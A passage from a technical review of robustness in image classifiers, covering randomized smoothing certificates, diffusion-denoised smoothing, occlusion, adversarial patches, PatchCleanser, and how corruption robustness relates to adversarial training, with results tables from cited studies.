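The right-hand inequality is the isoperimetric inequality, and smoothing relies on the left-hand one. Both can hold with equality for a linear classifier. Cohen and colleagues show that smoothing a two-class linear classifier does not change any of its decisions, and that R then equals the distance to its boundary.

### Counting the votes

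Nobody can calculate pA exactly for a large network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it by sampling:

1. Run f on 100 noisy copies and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Run f on 100,000 fresh noisy copies and count how many get that label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower limit for pA that is correct with 99.9% confidence.
4. If the limit is above one half, return the label and the radius σ Φ⁻¹(limit). Otherwise, abstain.

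The last step assigns all the remaining probability to a single rival class, which can only make the radius smaller. The guarantee is statistical, and for each picture the procedure has at most a 0.1% chance of returning a radius that is too large.

If 99,000 of the 100,000 copies get the label "dog", the certified radius is 1.14, just below the exact value of 1.16. If 99 of only 100 copies get that label, the radius drops to about 0.67. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius cannot exceed about 3.8σ, because a few undetected errors remain possible.

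All this sampling is slow. Certifying one ImageNet picture took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds, and *RRISE* (2026) puts the time for all 50,000 validation pictures at more than 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports a nearly tenfold speed-up from treating the network as locally linear and calculating the effect of the noise. Predicting a label without a radius is much faster. Using 100 copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15 seconds per picture and got 65% of ImageNet pictures right, abstaining on 12%.

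### Why average accuracy in noise is not enough

Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test pictures that g labels correctly with a radius of at least r. A picture counts only if f's accuracy on its noisy copies is at least Φ(r/σ). At σ = 0.5, the required accuracy is 84.1% for a radius of 0.5, 97.7% for a radius of 1 and 99.87% for a radius of 1.5.

Two models with the same average accuracy in noise can therefore have very different certified accuracy. Suppose one model labels every noisy copy correctly for 80% of the pictures and none correctly for the rest, while another labels 80% of the copies correctly for every picture. Both are 80% accurate in noise, so a corruption benchmark that reports only the average would give them the same score. At a radius of 0.5, however, the first model has a certified accuracy of 80% and the second has zero.

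An ordinary network makes a poor base classifier because it wasn't trained on such noisy pictures, so Cohen and colleagues trained theirs with Gaussian augmentation at the same σ. More noise allows larger radii but destroys more of the picture. At σ = 0.25, their ImageNet classifier got 67% of clean pictures right and had a certified accuracy of 49% at radius 0.5. At σ = 1, it had a certified accuracy of 12% at radius 3, but its clean accuracy was only 44%.

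### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee applies to g, not to f used on its own, which is how smoothing differs from plain Gaussian augmentation. As Li and colleagues recount, Valentina Zantedeschi and colleagues proposed training on Gaussian noise as a defense in 2017, and Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner later found it ineffective. Augmentation reduces errors in noise but can leave rare ones close to the picture, like the one near the panda photograph. A vote outweighs these rare errors, but an attacker can exploit them when f is run only once. When Li and colleagues set the noise in their own method to zero, the model became vulnerable.

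The guarantee is much weaker for changes measured in other norms. An l-infinity attack that changes each of n values by up to ε can have an l2 length of up to ε√n, so an l2 radius of R guarantees an l-infinity radius of only R/√n. On CIFAR-10, the l2 radius of 1.16 becomes 5.3/255, short of the standard 8/255. On ImageNet, it becomes less than 1/255. Guaranteeing the standard 4/255 there would take an l2 radius of about 6.1, which requires σ of at least 1.6 with 100,000 copies, even if f never made a mistake.

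Higher resolution only partly explains this. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger pictures can tolerate more noise, because averaging neighbouring pixels cancels some of it. If σ grows in proportion to √n, so does R, and the l-infinity guarantee stays the same. But the smoothing results in the ImageNet table below all use σ of 1 or less. Other kinds of noise suit other norms. For example, Li and colleagues use Laplace noise to get a guarantee in l1, the sum of the absolute changes. Certificates against stickers and other patches usually rely on masking parts of the picture instead.

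The guarantee stops at R, though g may still resist attack beyond it. Cohen and colleagues construct a case in which g never changes its answer at any distance, but the certified radius is as close to zero as one likes. Certified accuracy is therefore a lower bound on robustness, and accuracy under attack is an upper bound. Li and colleagues found a noticeable gap between the two on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Their attacks averaged gradients over many noise samples to keep randomness from hiding the direction to follow. Against these attacks, smoothing did slightly worse than a leading form of adversarial training when the changes to the image were small and better when they were large.

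An attacker can also exploit abstention. A change slightly smaller than R can bring the vote close to a tie, and the sampling procedure may then return no answer even though the exact vote would still be correct.

### Borrowing a denoiser

Training a new classifier for each noise level is inconvenient, and these classifiers are less accurate than the best ordinary ones. *Denoised Smoothing* (Salman, Sun and colleagues, 2020) instead puts a denoiser, a network trained to remove noise, in front of an existing classifier. The theorem still applies because f can be anything, including a denoiser followed by a classifier. But the method's certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 was 33%, compared with 49% for Cohen and colleagues.

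Much better denoisers came from image generation. A diffusion model generates pictures by starting with pure noise and removing it in steps, so it has learned to denoise at many noise levels. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) combines a public diffusion model with a public classifier, without retraining either. The method picks the diffusion step that corresponds to noise of strength σ, denoises the picture once and classifies the result. Certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 rose to 71.1%.

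One pass through the model worked better than its usual series of steps. Each step adds fresh noise, and the model fills in sharp details that may belong to a different object. A single pass leaves the picture blurred but mostly faithful to the original. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) also found that the variance from extra steps reduced clean accuracy on ImageNet. But a sampler that adds no fresh noise beat the single pass in tests by Carlini and colleagues on CIFAR-10.

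This is the most direct evidence that handling noise well can produce resistance to attack. Nobody had trained either network against attacks, yet together they gave a proven level of robustness. Part of the gain came from the strong classifier, which gets 88.6% of clean ImageNet pictures right by itself. In *Robust Representation Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*, Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) reran the method with a smaller classifier that gets 81.35% right, and got a certified accuracy of 61.0% at radius 0.5.

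Lei and colleagues also trained a single network to both denoise and classify images. It certified an image in 1 minute 41 seconds using 100,000 noisy copies, while the diffusion method took 3 minutes 52 seconds using 10,000 copies when they reran it.

Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, trained the classifier to tolerate the denoiser's mistakes. If the denoiser estimates the noise as ẑ when it is really z, the classifier receives x + σ(z − ẑ) instead of x. They searched for noise that made this error as harmful as possible, then trained the classifier on the resulting inputs. This is adversarial training, but its purpose is to raise accuracy in random noise, which alone determines the certificate.

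The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet, in percent, at each l2 radius:

| Method | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 49 | 37 | 29 | 19 | 15 | 12 |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 71.1 | 54.3 | 38.1 | 29.5 | – | 13.1 |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 64.0 | 51.2 | 40.0 | 32.6 | 25.0 | – |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 74 | 64 | 56 | 40 | 38 | 29 |

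Each figure uses the best noise level for its radius, so no single classifier achieves a whole row. The highest figures, from Hedayatnia and colleagues, come from only 100 pictures. Their 74% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points either way, so its lead over the 71.1% from 2022 could be due to chance. Their improvement at larger radii is more convincing. At radius 1.5 they certified 56% of pictures, compared with 49% for the earlier diffusion method with a fine-tuned classifier.

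Guaranteeing larger radii still lowers clean accuracy a lot. The classifier used by Carlini and colleagues gets 88.6% of clean pictures right by itself. Inside their system, it gets 82.8% right at σ = 0.25, 77.1% at σ = 0.5 and 60.0% at σ = 1. Hedayatnia and colleagues report clean accuracy of 79% for their results up to radius 1.5 and 68% beyond it.

Some certificates need no noise. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) builds a network whose output provably cannot change faster than its input, so the gap between its class scores gives a guaranteed radius with no sampling and no chance of error. With up to two billion parameters, it reached 22.4% certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 1, with 41.0% clean accuracy. A version trained for smaller attacks reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 0.14, with 57.0% clean accuracy. At radius 1, voting over noisy copies still certifies more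 than twice as many pictures.

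## Do occlusion and clutter relate to attacks as noise does?

Randomized smoothing and the half-space formula both depend on Gaussian noise, which changes every pixel value a little and favours no direction. Occlusion and clutter do neither. An occluder, such as a lamp post in front of a car, replaces only part of the picture, which removes evidence about the object. Clutter adds evidence about other objects, which may not touch the one being classified.

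Occlusion also makes large changes. On a 224 by 224 ImageNet picture, a square 32 pixels wide covers about 2% of the area and contains 3,072 colour values. If an occluder changes each of these by 0.5, the total change has an l2 length of about 27.7. An attacker with the usual l-infinity budget of 4/255 can reach at most 6.1, even by changing every value in the picture.

### Why the Gaussian formula has no counterpart

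Accuracy under occlusion doesn't give the distance to the nearest error, even for a linear classifier with two classes, where the half-space formula is exact. Suppose the classifier computes a score a · x + b from a picture x and is right when the score is positive. The distance from x to the boundary is then the score divided by the length of a. Blacking out part of the picture sets the values there to zero, which removes that part's contribution to the score.

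We can now divide the picture into tiles and add extra weights v to a, chosen so that their contributions cancel out within each tile. The score stays the same for the whole picture and for every version with some tiles blacked out, so blacking out tiles cannot reveal the extra weights. But the distance to the boundary is now the score divided by the length of a + v, and a large enough v makes this distance as small as we like. Gaussian noise would reveal the extra weights, because it makes the score vary with standard deviation σ times the length of a + v.

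Occlusion also makes it less safe to assume that the right answer stays the same, because a big enough occluder hides the object completely, and no classifier can then be expected to name it.

### The worst case is a patch

The natural worst-case version of occlusion is the adversarial patch, a small region that the attacker may place anywhere and fill with any pixel values. The attacked picture is

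r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ u

where r is 0 inside the patch and 1 outside it, u is any picture at all, and ⊙ multiplies pixel by pixel. The budget limits the area of the patch instead of the size of the change. An attacker can print such a patch and stick it on a real object.

Patches are very effective against ordinary networks. In *PatchCleanser*, Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021) attacked an undefended network that classifies 84.8% of clean ImageNet pictures correctly. Its accuracy on 1,000 test pictures fell to 1.7% with 100 attack steps and the patch at one random position, and to zero with 200 steps and ten positions to try.

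### Transformers with missing tiles

That network was a vision transformer, a kind of network that stays unusually accurate when parts of the picture are missing. It cuts the picture into tiles, usually 196, and uses a mechanism called attention to set how much each tile draws on the others. A convolutional network such as ResNet-50 instead applies the same fixed filters across the whole picture.

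Naseer, Ranasinghe and colleagues (2021), in *Intriguing Properties of Vision Transformers*, blacked out random tiles in the 50,000 ImageNet validation pictures. With half of the tiles missing, DeiT-S, a small transformer, still got 70% of the pictures right, while ResNet-50 got 0.1%, the same as guessing among 1,000 classes. A larger version, DeiT-B, got 37% right with 90% of the picture missing. Transformers also did better than ResNet-50 when the missing tiles showed the main object.

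Some of this gap may come from training, since DeiT models train on much more heavily altered pictures than the standard ResNet-50 does. ResNet-50's collapse also shows how different occlusion is from anything it trained on. Its internal features for the half-covered pictures correlated at only 0.13 with those for the originals, compared with 0.77 for DeiT-B.

Naseer and colleagues found that transformers also resisted attacks better, whether the attack made small changes to the whole picture or added an adversarial patch. However, both attacks were fairly weak, because PGD took only five steps and the patch attack was universal, using one patch for many pictures.

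A stronger attack reversed the result for patches. Gu, Tresp and Qin (2021), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Patch Perturbations?*, trained ResNets with exactly the same settings as DeiT models of similar size. They then damaged some tiles with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions at the highest severity, or let a white-box attacker rewrite a few tiles over 10,000 steps. The table gives the share of pictures that each model then got wrong, among pictures that both had classified correctly:

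| Change to the picture | DeiT-small | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| 96 tiles with natural damage | 7.4% | 18.2% |
| All 196 tiles with natural damage | 38.9% | 49.8% |
| 1 adversarial tile | 61.5% | 30.6% |
| 2 adversarial tiles | 95.4% | 59.3% |
| 4 adversarial tiles | 100% | 87.2% |

One adversarial patch harmed the transformer far more than natural damage to half the image. In this pair of models and in a pair of smaller ones, the model that better tolerated natural local damage was easier to attack with a patch, so choosing by that tolerance would have selected the more vulnerable model.

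Gu and colleagues attribute both results to attention. The transformer gives less weight to naturally damaged tiles, so they do little harm, but an attacker can design a tile that draws attention. After the attack, the pixel that most affected the transformer's output was inside the adversarial tile 8.3% of the time, compared with 0.17% for ResNet-50.

### Networks that look for occluders

Compositional networks handle occlusion more explicitly. Kortylewski, He and colleagues (2020), in *Compositional Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the early layers of an ordinary network, VGG-16, and replaced the part that makes the final decision. For each class, the new part learns which features to expect at each position, for instance where a car's wheels should be. It also learns an occluder model from pictures that contain none of the target objects. The score for a class y is

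s(y) = Σ over positions p of max(E(p, y), O(p))

where E measures how well the features at p fit the class, and O measures how well they fit an occluder. If the occluder model fits best for every class, that position adds the same amount to every score and has no effect on the decision.

Kortylewski and colleagues trained these networks on unobstructed vehicles and tested them with other objects pasted over 60% to 80% of each vehicle. The best compositional network classified 88.4% correctly and VGG-16 62.2%, although both were over 99% accurate without occlusion. On photographs with the same amount of real occlusion, they classified 86.3% and 63.0% correctly, but there were only 73 such photographs.

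Training VGG-16 on partly covered pictures improved its accuracy on the 73 photographs. Cutout, which masks random squares in the training pictures, raised it to 75.3%, and pasting in more varied occluders raised it to 80.8%. The compositional network still scored higher, although its training pictures included no occluded vehicles.

These experiments included no attacks. Cosgrove, Kortylewski and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness Out of the Box*, later tested compositional networks against black-box patch attacks, in which the attacker can query the model but cannot see its weights. One attack, Texture PatchAttack, chose pieces from a library of adversarial textures, and the other, Sparse-RS, searched for pixel values at random. For comparison, they also tested VGG-16 after adversarial training on patches, using a method from *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*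 (2020). These are the success rates on vehicles with up to 10% of the picture covered:

| Network | Texture, 1 patch | Texture, 4 patches | Random search, 1 patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 91.6% | 95.4% | 99.6% |
| VGG-16, adversarially trained | 34.2% | 79.5% | 75.4% |
| Compositional | 7.8% | 24.9% | 18.0% |

This is the best evidence that tolerance of occlusion can carry over to patch attacks. The compositional network had no adversarial training, yet it was much harder to fool than a network trained to resist attacks. But its defense weakened as the attacks grew: the texture attack succeeded 49.2% of the time with eight patches and 71.8% of the time when it could cover half the image.

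The advantage was also much smaller on German traffic signs, where the patches covered 1% of the picture. The basic compositional network got only 61.7% of clean signs right, because it confused signs that differ only in their digits. An improved version reached 93.0% by using an ordinary network whenever that network was confident. Random-search attacks fooled this version 75.8% of the time, only slightly less than the 79.4% for the adversarially trained VGG-16.

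Cosgrove and colleagues did not test white-box attacks, and the transformer results show how much a stronger attack can matter. An attacker who knew the weights could try to build a patch whose features fit a wrong class better than they fit the occluder model. Cosgrove and colleagues also did not test small changes across the whole image. The occluder model gives no obvious protection against these, because VGG-16 still computes the features and a small-norm attack can alter them at every position at once.

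### Adding an object

The evidence on clutter comes from object detectors, which draw a box around each object in a picture and label it. Rosenfeld, Zemel and Tsotsos (2018), in *The Elephant in the Room*, cut an object out of one photograph and pasted it into another at many positions. When they moved an elephant around a living room, the detector sometimes missed the elephant or called it a chair. With the elephant at some positions, the detector also stopped detecting a cup and a book elsewhere in the room.

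They measured this on 29 pictures by comparing the detector's boxes for the original objects before and after adding the new object. They counted a position as harmful if the average overlap between matching boxes of the same class fell below one half. On average, 20.6% of positions were harmful. Some of this was due to occlusion, but 4.5% of positions were still harmful when the new object covered none of the original ones.

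In one picture, a detector labelled a partly visible cat as a zebra. Blanking everything outside the cat's box didn't change the label, but blanking the non-cat pixels inside it as well corrected the label. Filling the area outside the box with random values then changed the label to "dog". Rosenfeld and colleagues suggest that the detector mixes features of the object with features of its surroundings. Their pasted objects also have sharp, unnatural edges, which may account for some of the errors.

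Moving an object at random measures average-case robustness, but an attacker who can choose its position can simply search for one that causes errors. If 4.5% of positions are harmful, testing 1,000 positions will find about 45 harmful ones without using gradients. Rosenfeld and colleagues did not test whether detectors that cope better with clutter also resist patches or small-norm attacks, so their results show a shared weakness but not whether the two kinds of robustness are correlated.

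### Newer vision-language models

Recent vision-language models, which answer written questions about pictures, seem to cope fairly well with simple masks. *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested nine of them on 49 kinds of alteration, including a central mask, randomly placed masks and a grid of masks. On a set of everyday visual questions, turning the picture upside down lowered average accuracy more than any of the three kinds of mask did at full strength. But the questions were multiple choice, and the models could answer around 40% of them without the picture, so the drop in accuracy understates how much visual information a mask removes.

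Harder tests of occlusion now exist. *Beyond the Visible* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) introduced 4,588 questions about scenes in which objects cover one another. *LIBERO-Occ* (2026) found that models that control robots relied much more on a second camera view when something in the scene blocked the first.

Work on patch attacks against these models is at an earlier stage. *InfraPatch* (2026) and *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs* (2026) both develop such attacks, and *InfraPatch* reports that most existing evaluations use small changes to the whole image. Saxena and colleagues' benchmark does not include attacks, so it cannot show whether the models that handle masks best are also the hardest to fool with a patch.

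### A guarantee from pairs of masks

Tolerance of occlusion can nevertheless provide a proven defense against patches, much as tolerance of noise does in randomized smoothing. PatchCleanser, a defense by Xiang and colleagues, works with any classifier. It needs a set of masks in which at least one hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is.

Take a picture that is a single row of ten pixels, and a patch two pixels wide. Three masks are enough:

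- A hides pixels 1 to 4.
- B hides pixels 4 to 7.
- C hides pixels 7 to 10.

The patch has nine possible positions, and each lies entirely within one of the masks A, B and C. Suppose the clean picture shows a dog, and the classifier outputs "dog" with any one or any two of the masks applied. PatchCleanser is then correct wherever the patch is and whatever it contains.

To see why, put the patch on pixels 5 and 6. Only B hides it, so the attacker may control the answers under A and C, but the answer under B must be "dog". PatchCleanser then proceeds as follows:

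1. It classifies the picture under each mask. If all the answers agree, it returns that answer, which must be "dog" because B gives "dog".
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer is in the minority and adds every mask in the set to it, one at a time. If the answer never changes, it returns that answer.
3. If no minority answer passes this test, it returns the majority answer.

Suppose the attacker makes the classifier answer "cat" under masks A and C. "Dog" is the minority answer, and it passes the test because B hides the patch, so the classifier is right under BA, B alone and BC. If the attacker instead gets "fox" under A, that answer fails because adding B hides the patch and changes the answer back to "dog". A wrong answer can never pass, and if the majority is wrong, "dog" is in the minority and passes.

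One mistake can break the guarantee. Suppose the classifier is right in every case except BC, where it answers "cat". The attacker again gets "cat" under A and C. PatchCleanser rejects "dog" because adding C to B changes the answer, and it returns the majority answer, "cat".

This is why average accuracy under occlusion is not enough. Xiang and colleagues normally use 36 masks and check all 666 combinations of one or two masks. For a patch 32 pixels wide on an ImageNet picture, each mask is 64 pixels wide, so two masks hide at most about 16% of the picture. That is much less than losing half the tiles, but the classifier has to be right for every combination. A model that got 665 of the 666 combinations right on every picture would have an average accuracy above 99.8% and a certified accuracy of zero.

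PatchCleanser with a vision transformer correctly classified 83.9% of clean ImageNet images and guaranteed the right answer on 62.1% against any square patch covering 2% of the image. The best earlier defense guaranteed 26.0%. When Xiang and colleagues attacked the same kind of network without the masks, its accuracy fell to zero, so the guarantee depends on the whole procedure, as it does in smoothing.

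Training with Cutout often raised the guarantee a great deal, though it hardly changed clean accuracy in most cases:

| Classifier and dataset | Clean accuracy, without and with Cutout | Certified accuracy, without and with Cutout |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, house numbers | 96.6%, 96.9% | 0.9%, 65.3% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 94.3%, 97.8% | 39.4%, 78.8% |
| ResNet, ImageNet | 81.1%, 81.6% | 41.6%, 53.0% |
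| Transformer, ImageNet | 83.6%, 83.9% | 59.4%, 62.1% |

This is direct evidence that training on random occlusion can improve worst-case robustness to patches, at least when combined with a procedure like this one. The transformer gained little, perhaps because it already handled masks well. *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training* (2026) goes further by masking every training picture. The guarantee still holds because the proof doesn't depend on how the classifier was trained.

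The masks must suit the attack. In a test on 500 ImageNet pictures, certified accuracy was 68.2% against a square patch covering 1% of the picture, but 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of that area and 45.8% when there were two squares. Masking is also slow, taking about 670 milliseconds per picture instead of 17. *CertMask* (2025) reports higher certified accuracy, and the computation it needs for certification grows only in proportion to the number of masks. *PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends PatchCleanser to pictures with several correct labels.

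Certification also starts from a clean picture, but a system in use may receive one that already has a patch. *MRCert* (2026) shows why more masks don't solve this. An attacker could add a second patch to the picture, so certifying it requires a defense against two patches. But that defense must allow for pictures that already have two patches when they arrive, and an attacker could add two more, so it would have to handle four.

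None of these guarantees covers small changes to the whole image. An l-infinity attacker can alter every pixel, so no mask removes the attack. If the change produces the same wrong answer under all 36 masks, PatchCleanser returns that answer at the first step.

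## Does training for one kind of robustness produce the other?

Training on random occlusion helped PatchCleanser because its procedure turns accuracy on masked images into a guarantee against patches. Most networks have no such procedure, so any protection against attacks would have to come from the training alone. Researchers test for this by training the same kind of network in different ways and measuring each version's accuracy on degraded images and under attack.

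### Training on ten kinds of damage

Laugros and colleagues tested this in both directions. They trained ResNet-18 networks on a smaller dataset built from ImageNet images, with five classes (bird, dog, insect, primate and fish). They chose ten perturbations: Gaussian noise, blur, interference patterns, square occluders, rotation, translation, upside-down flips, and changes in contrast, brightness and colour. Their score is accuracy on altered images divided by accuracy on clean ones, so a score of 1 means that the alteration does not reduce accuracy.

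The ordinary network averaged 0.85 over the ten perturbations. A network trained on all ten averaged 0.97, but under white-box PGD it scored 0.01, compared with 0.00 for the ordinary network. Tests on a larger network, ResNet-50, led to the same conclusions.

A score near zero can hide a small improvement. The attacks used random l-infinity budgets between about 1/255 and 13/255, and an ordinary network fails at nearly all of these. If the training had raised the size of the smallest perturbation that causes an error from 0.5/255 to 1/255, the score would hardly have changed. However, the evaluation also included weaker black-box attacks, which used the gradients of a different network. Under black-box PGD, the ordinary network scored 0.73, which left plenty of room for improvement, but the network trained on all ten perturbations also scored 0.73.

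Robustness doesn't even carry over well from one kind of natural degradation to another. Training on blur didn't help with noise, and when Laugros and colleagues trained a network on every perturbation except Gaussian noise, its score on Gaussian noise rose only from 0.81 to 0.83. However, training on speckle noise raised the score on salt-and-pepper noise from 0.79 to 0.96, and training on any one kind of blur helped with the others.

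Vision transformers, a newer type of network, show the same pattern. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that further training on blur made one better at classifying blurred pictures but not noisy ones, and that training on noise didn't help with blur. (The "adversarial" training in the title used blur and noise, not attacks.) If training on blur doesn't prepare a network for noise, it's not surprising that neither kind of training prepares it for changes an attacker has chosen.

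### Gains and losses that cancel

In the other direction, adversarial training with PGD raised the white-box PGD score from 0.00 to 0.42. It also changed many of the scores on natural damage:

| Perturbation | Ordinary network | PGD-trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Interference patterns | 0.81 | 0.88 |
| Upside-down flip | 0.78 | 0.79 |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.94 |
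| Colour | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Rotation | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Brightness | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| Translation | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Contrast | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Mean | 0.85 | 0.85 |

In this half of the experiment, adversarial training greatly improved robustness to noise and blur but substantially reduced robustness to translation and to changes in contrast and brightness. The two kinds of robustness are therefore not independent, since independence would have left the individual scores roughly unchanged. The mean stayed at 0.85 only because the gains and losses happened to cancel over these ten perturbations.

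The mean depends on which corruptions are included. Laugros and colleagues kept only one kind of noise and one kind of blur, because training on one kind of noise helps with other kinds, and the same is true of blur. ImageNet-C has three kinds of noise and four of blur. If the table above is weighted the same way, the mean is 0.83 for the ordinary network and 0.88 for the PGD-trained one. This difference in weighting probably explains part of why Laugros and colleagues disagree with Ford and colleagues about adversarial training.

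Ford and colleagues' results on CIFAR-10-C are just as uneven across corruptions. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over the five severities. The last column is for Gaussian augmentation with a maximum σ of 0.1.

| Corruption | Ordinary training | Adversarial training | Gaussian augmentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Frosted-glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
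| JPEG compression | 77.2 | 85.4 | 90.0 |
| Motion blur | 81.2 | 80.5 | 71.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |
| Overall | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |

The overall figures leave out Gaussian noise because one of the networks had trained on it. Adversarial training did better than Gaussian augmentation on every kind of blur, but about four fifths of its gain on blur over ordinary training came from frosted-glass blur alone.

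Both methods reduced accuracy most on fog and contrast. At the worst contrast severity, accuracy was 85.7% for the ordinary network, 55.3% after adversarial training and 19.4% after Gaussian augmentation. The usual explanation involves spatial frequency, which is how coarse or fine a pattern is.

Gaussian augmentation also moved the nearest errors somewhat further away, so training on noise does give some protection against attacks. Training on Laugros and colleagues' wider mix of perturbations, which included Gaussian noise, had no such effect. The experiments differed in dataset, noise level and attack budget, so it's hard to say which of these explains the different results.

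### A smaller attack budget

The effect of adversarial training on accuracy on degraded pictures also depends on the perturbation budget. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the effectiveness of adversarial training against common corruptions*, noted that earlier researchers had mostly used published robust networks without adjusting the budget for degraded pictures. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with several l-infinity budgets. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C was 74.5% with ordinary training, 82.7% with a budget of 1/255 and 73.8% with the standard 8/255.

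They attribute this to lower clean accuracy at larger budgets, since a network that makes more mistakes on clean pictures also makes more on corrupted ones. At a budget of 1/255, clean accuracy fell only from 95.1% to 93.3%. The best budget for corruptions is therefore much smaller than the one researchers use to defend against attacks, so tuning the budget for one goal moves it away from the best value for the other. The benefit was much smaller on a 100-class version of ImageNet, where the best adversarial training raised accuracy on corrupted pictures from 47.5% to 48.4%.

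Kireev and colleagues also found a weakness in Gaussian augmentation. On CIFAR-10, nearly every copy made with noise of σ = 0.05 lies in a thin shell at an l2 distance of about 2.8 from the clean image. Training on these copies lowers the average loss in the shell but does not guarantee a low loss closer to the clean image. When they tested such a network at different noise levels, its loss was lowest close to σ = 0.05 and rose on both sides, even with weaker noise. An attacker with the usual l2 budget of 0.5 can reach only images well inside the shell, where this training provides no examples.

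Adding noise to only half of the training pictures largely fixed the problem. Accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 80.5% to 85.0%, compared with 83.4% for the best standard adversarial training. The gap was wider on the ImageNet subset, where adding noise, which takes little extra compute, reached 55.2% and adversarial training reached 48.4%. Part of this lead comes from the benchmark, which includes the same kind of noise, but these results give little reason to prefer adversarial training when the only goal is robustness to corruptions.

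Training with attacks that alter the network's internal features worked better than training with attacks on the pixels. Two pictures that look alike to a person tend to produce similar features, even if a small shift or distortion has changed many pixel values. At each training step, the method adds small worst-case changes to the features at several layers, without checking that any real picture could produce them. This gave 84.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10-C. Combined with AugMix, which applies random mixtures of ordinary image edits, it reached 88.5%, compared with 86.9% for AugMix alone.

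A more recent experiment on the full ImageNet fits the warning about large budgets. In *Narrowing Class-Wise Robustness Gaps in Adversarial Training*, Amerehi and Healy (2025) fine-tuned a trained ResNet-50 with ten epochs of adversarial training at a budget of 0.03, nearly twice the usual 4/255. Its error rate under PGD fell from 94.1% to 70.3%, but its average error on ImageNet-C rose from 58.1% to 71.4%, and its clean error rose from 20.9% to 32.2%.

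The adversarially trained network's lower clean accuracy doesn't explain all of this loss. Dividing corrupted accuracy by clean accuracy, as Laugros and colleagues do, gives 0.53 for the ordinary network and 0.42 for the adversarially trained one. So here the adversarially trained network also kept a smaller share of its clean accuracy when images were corrupted.

These results come from one network, and the choice of pretrained network may matter. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compared 1,440 ways of adapting pretrained networks for robustness, using 40 architectures and five types of perturbation. Convolutional networks pretrained on large labelled datasets often did best, although newer transformers and networks with robust pretraining have become popular.

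### Searching for the worst corruption

Another approach is to attack the network during training with corruptions instead of small pixel changes. *Defending Against Image Corruptions Through Adversarial Augmentations* (Calian, Stimberg and colleagues, 2021) does this with a method called AdversarialAugment, or AdA. AdA uses a second network that normally returns nearly the same picture it receives. Small changes to the second network's weights make it return a version with shifted colours, blur or other damage.

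For each training picture, AdA uses gradients to find the changes to the second network's weights that raise the classifier's loss the most, then trains the classifier on the resulting damaged picture. This is the same min-max problem as in adversarial training, except that the attacker controls those weights instead of the pixels. To keep the object recognisable, AdA limits the weight changes and checks that the picture still resembles the original.

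Calian and colleagues compared AdA with AugMix and DeepAugment. Like AdA, DeepAugment alters the weights of an image-to-image network, but it chooses the alterations at random from a fixed list. All figures in this table are percentages for CIFAR-10. Corruption error is the average error on CIFAR-10-C, and the last three columns show accuracy under a strong combination of attacks that includes AutoAttack.

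| Training | Corruption error | l-infinity 1/255 | l-infinity 4/255 | l2 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 25.2 | 24.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| AugMix | 13.1 | 28.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| DeepAugment, ten copies per picture | 8.3 | 64.7 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| AdA | 12.5 | 77.8 | 5.9 | 8.6 |
| AdA and AugMix | 8.8 | 68.3 | 1.0 | 2.3 |
| AdA, DeepAugment (ten copies) and AugMix | 7.8 | 77.7 | 13.9 | 18.6 |

AugMix nearly halved the corruption error, but attacks with the usual l2 budget still fooled the network on every image. DeepAugment training included no attacks, yet it raised accuracy at a budget of 1/255 from 24.2% to 64.7%. At 4/255, half the standard budget, accuracy was almost zero. Training on corruptions can therefore slightly increase the size of the perturbation needed to cause an error, but an evaluation that starts at a larger budget will miss this improvement. This may be one reason other researchers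 found no effect.

The rows with AdA show that a lower corruption error doesn't always mean better adversarial robustness. Adding AugMix to AdA cut the corruption error from 12.5% to 8.8%, but accuracy under the l2 attack fell from 8.6% to 2.3%. The best combination had almost the same corruption error as DeepAugment alone (7.8% compared with 8.3%) but about twelve times its accuracy under the l2 attack.

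AdA improves both kinds of robustness more than random augmentation does, and the best combination kept 94.9% clean accuracy. But 13.9% accuracy under attack at half the usual l-infinity budget is still weak. On ImageNet, at a reduced image size, the same combination lowered mean corruption error from 82.4 to 67.4 and raised accuracy under attack at a budget of 1/255 from 0.25% to 12.1%, but clean accuracy fell from 74.9% to 67.3%.

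### Robust to almost every change

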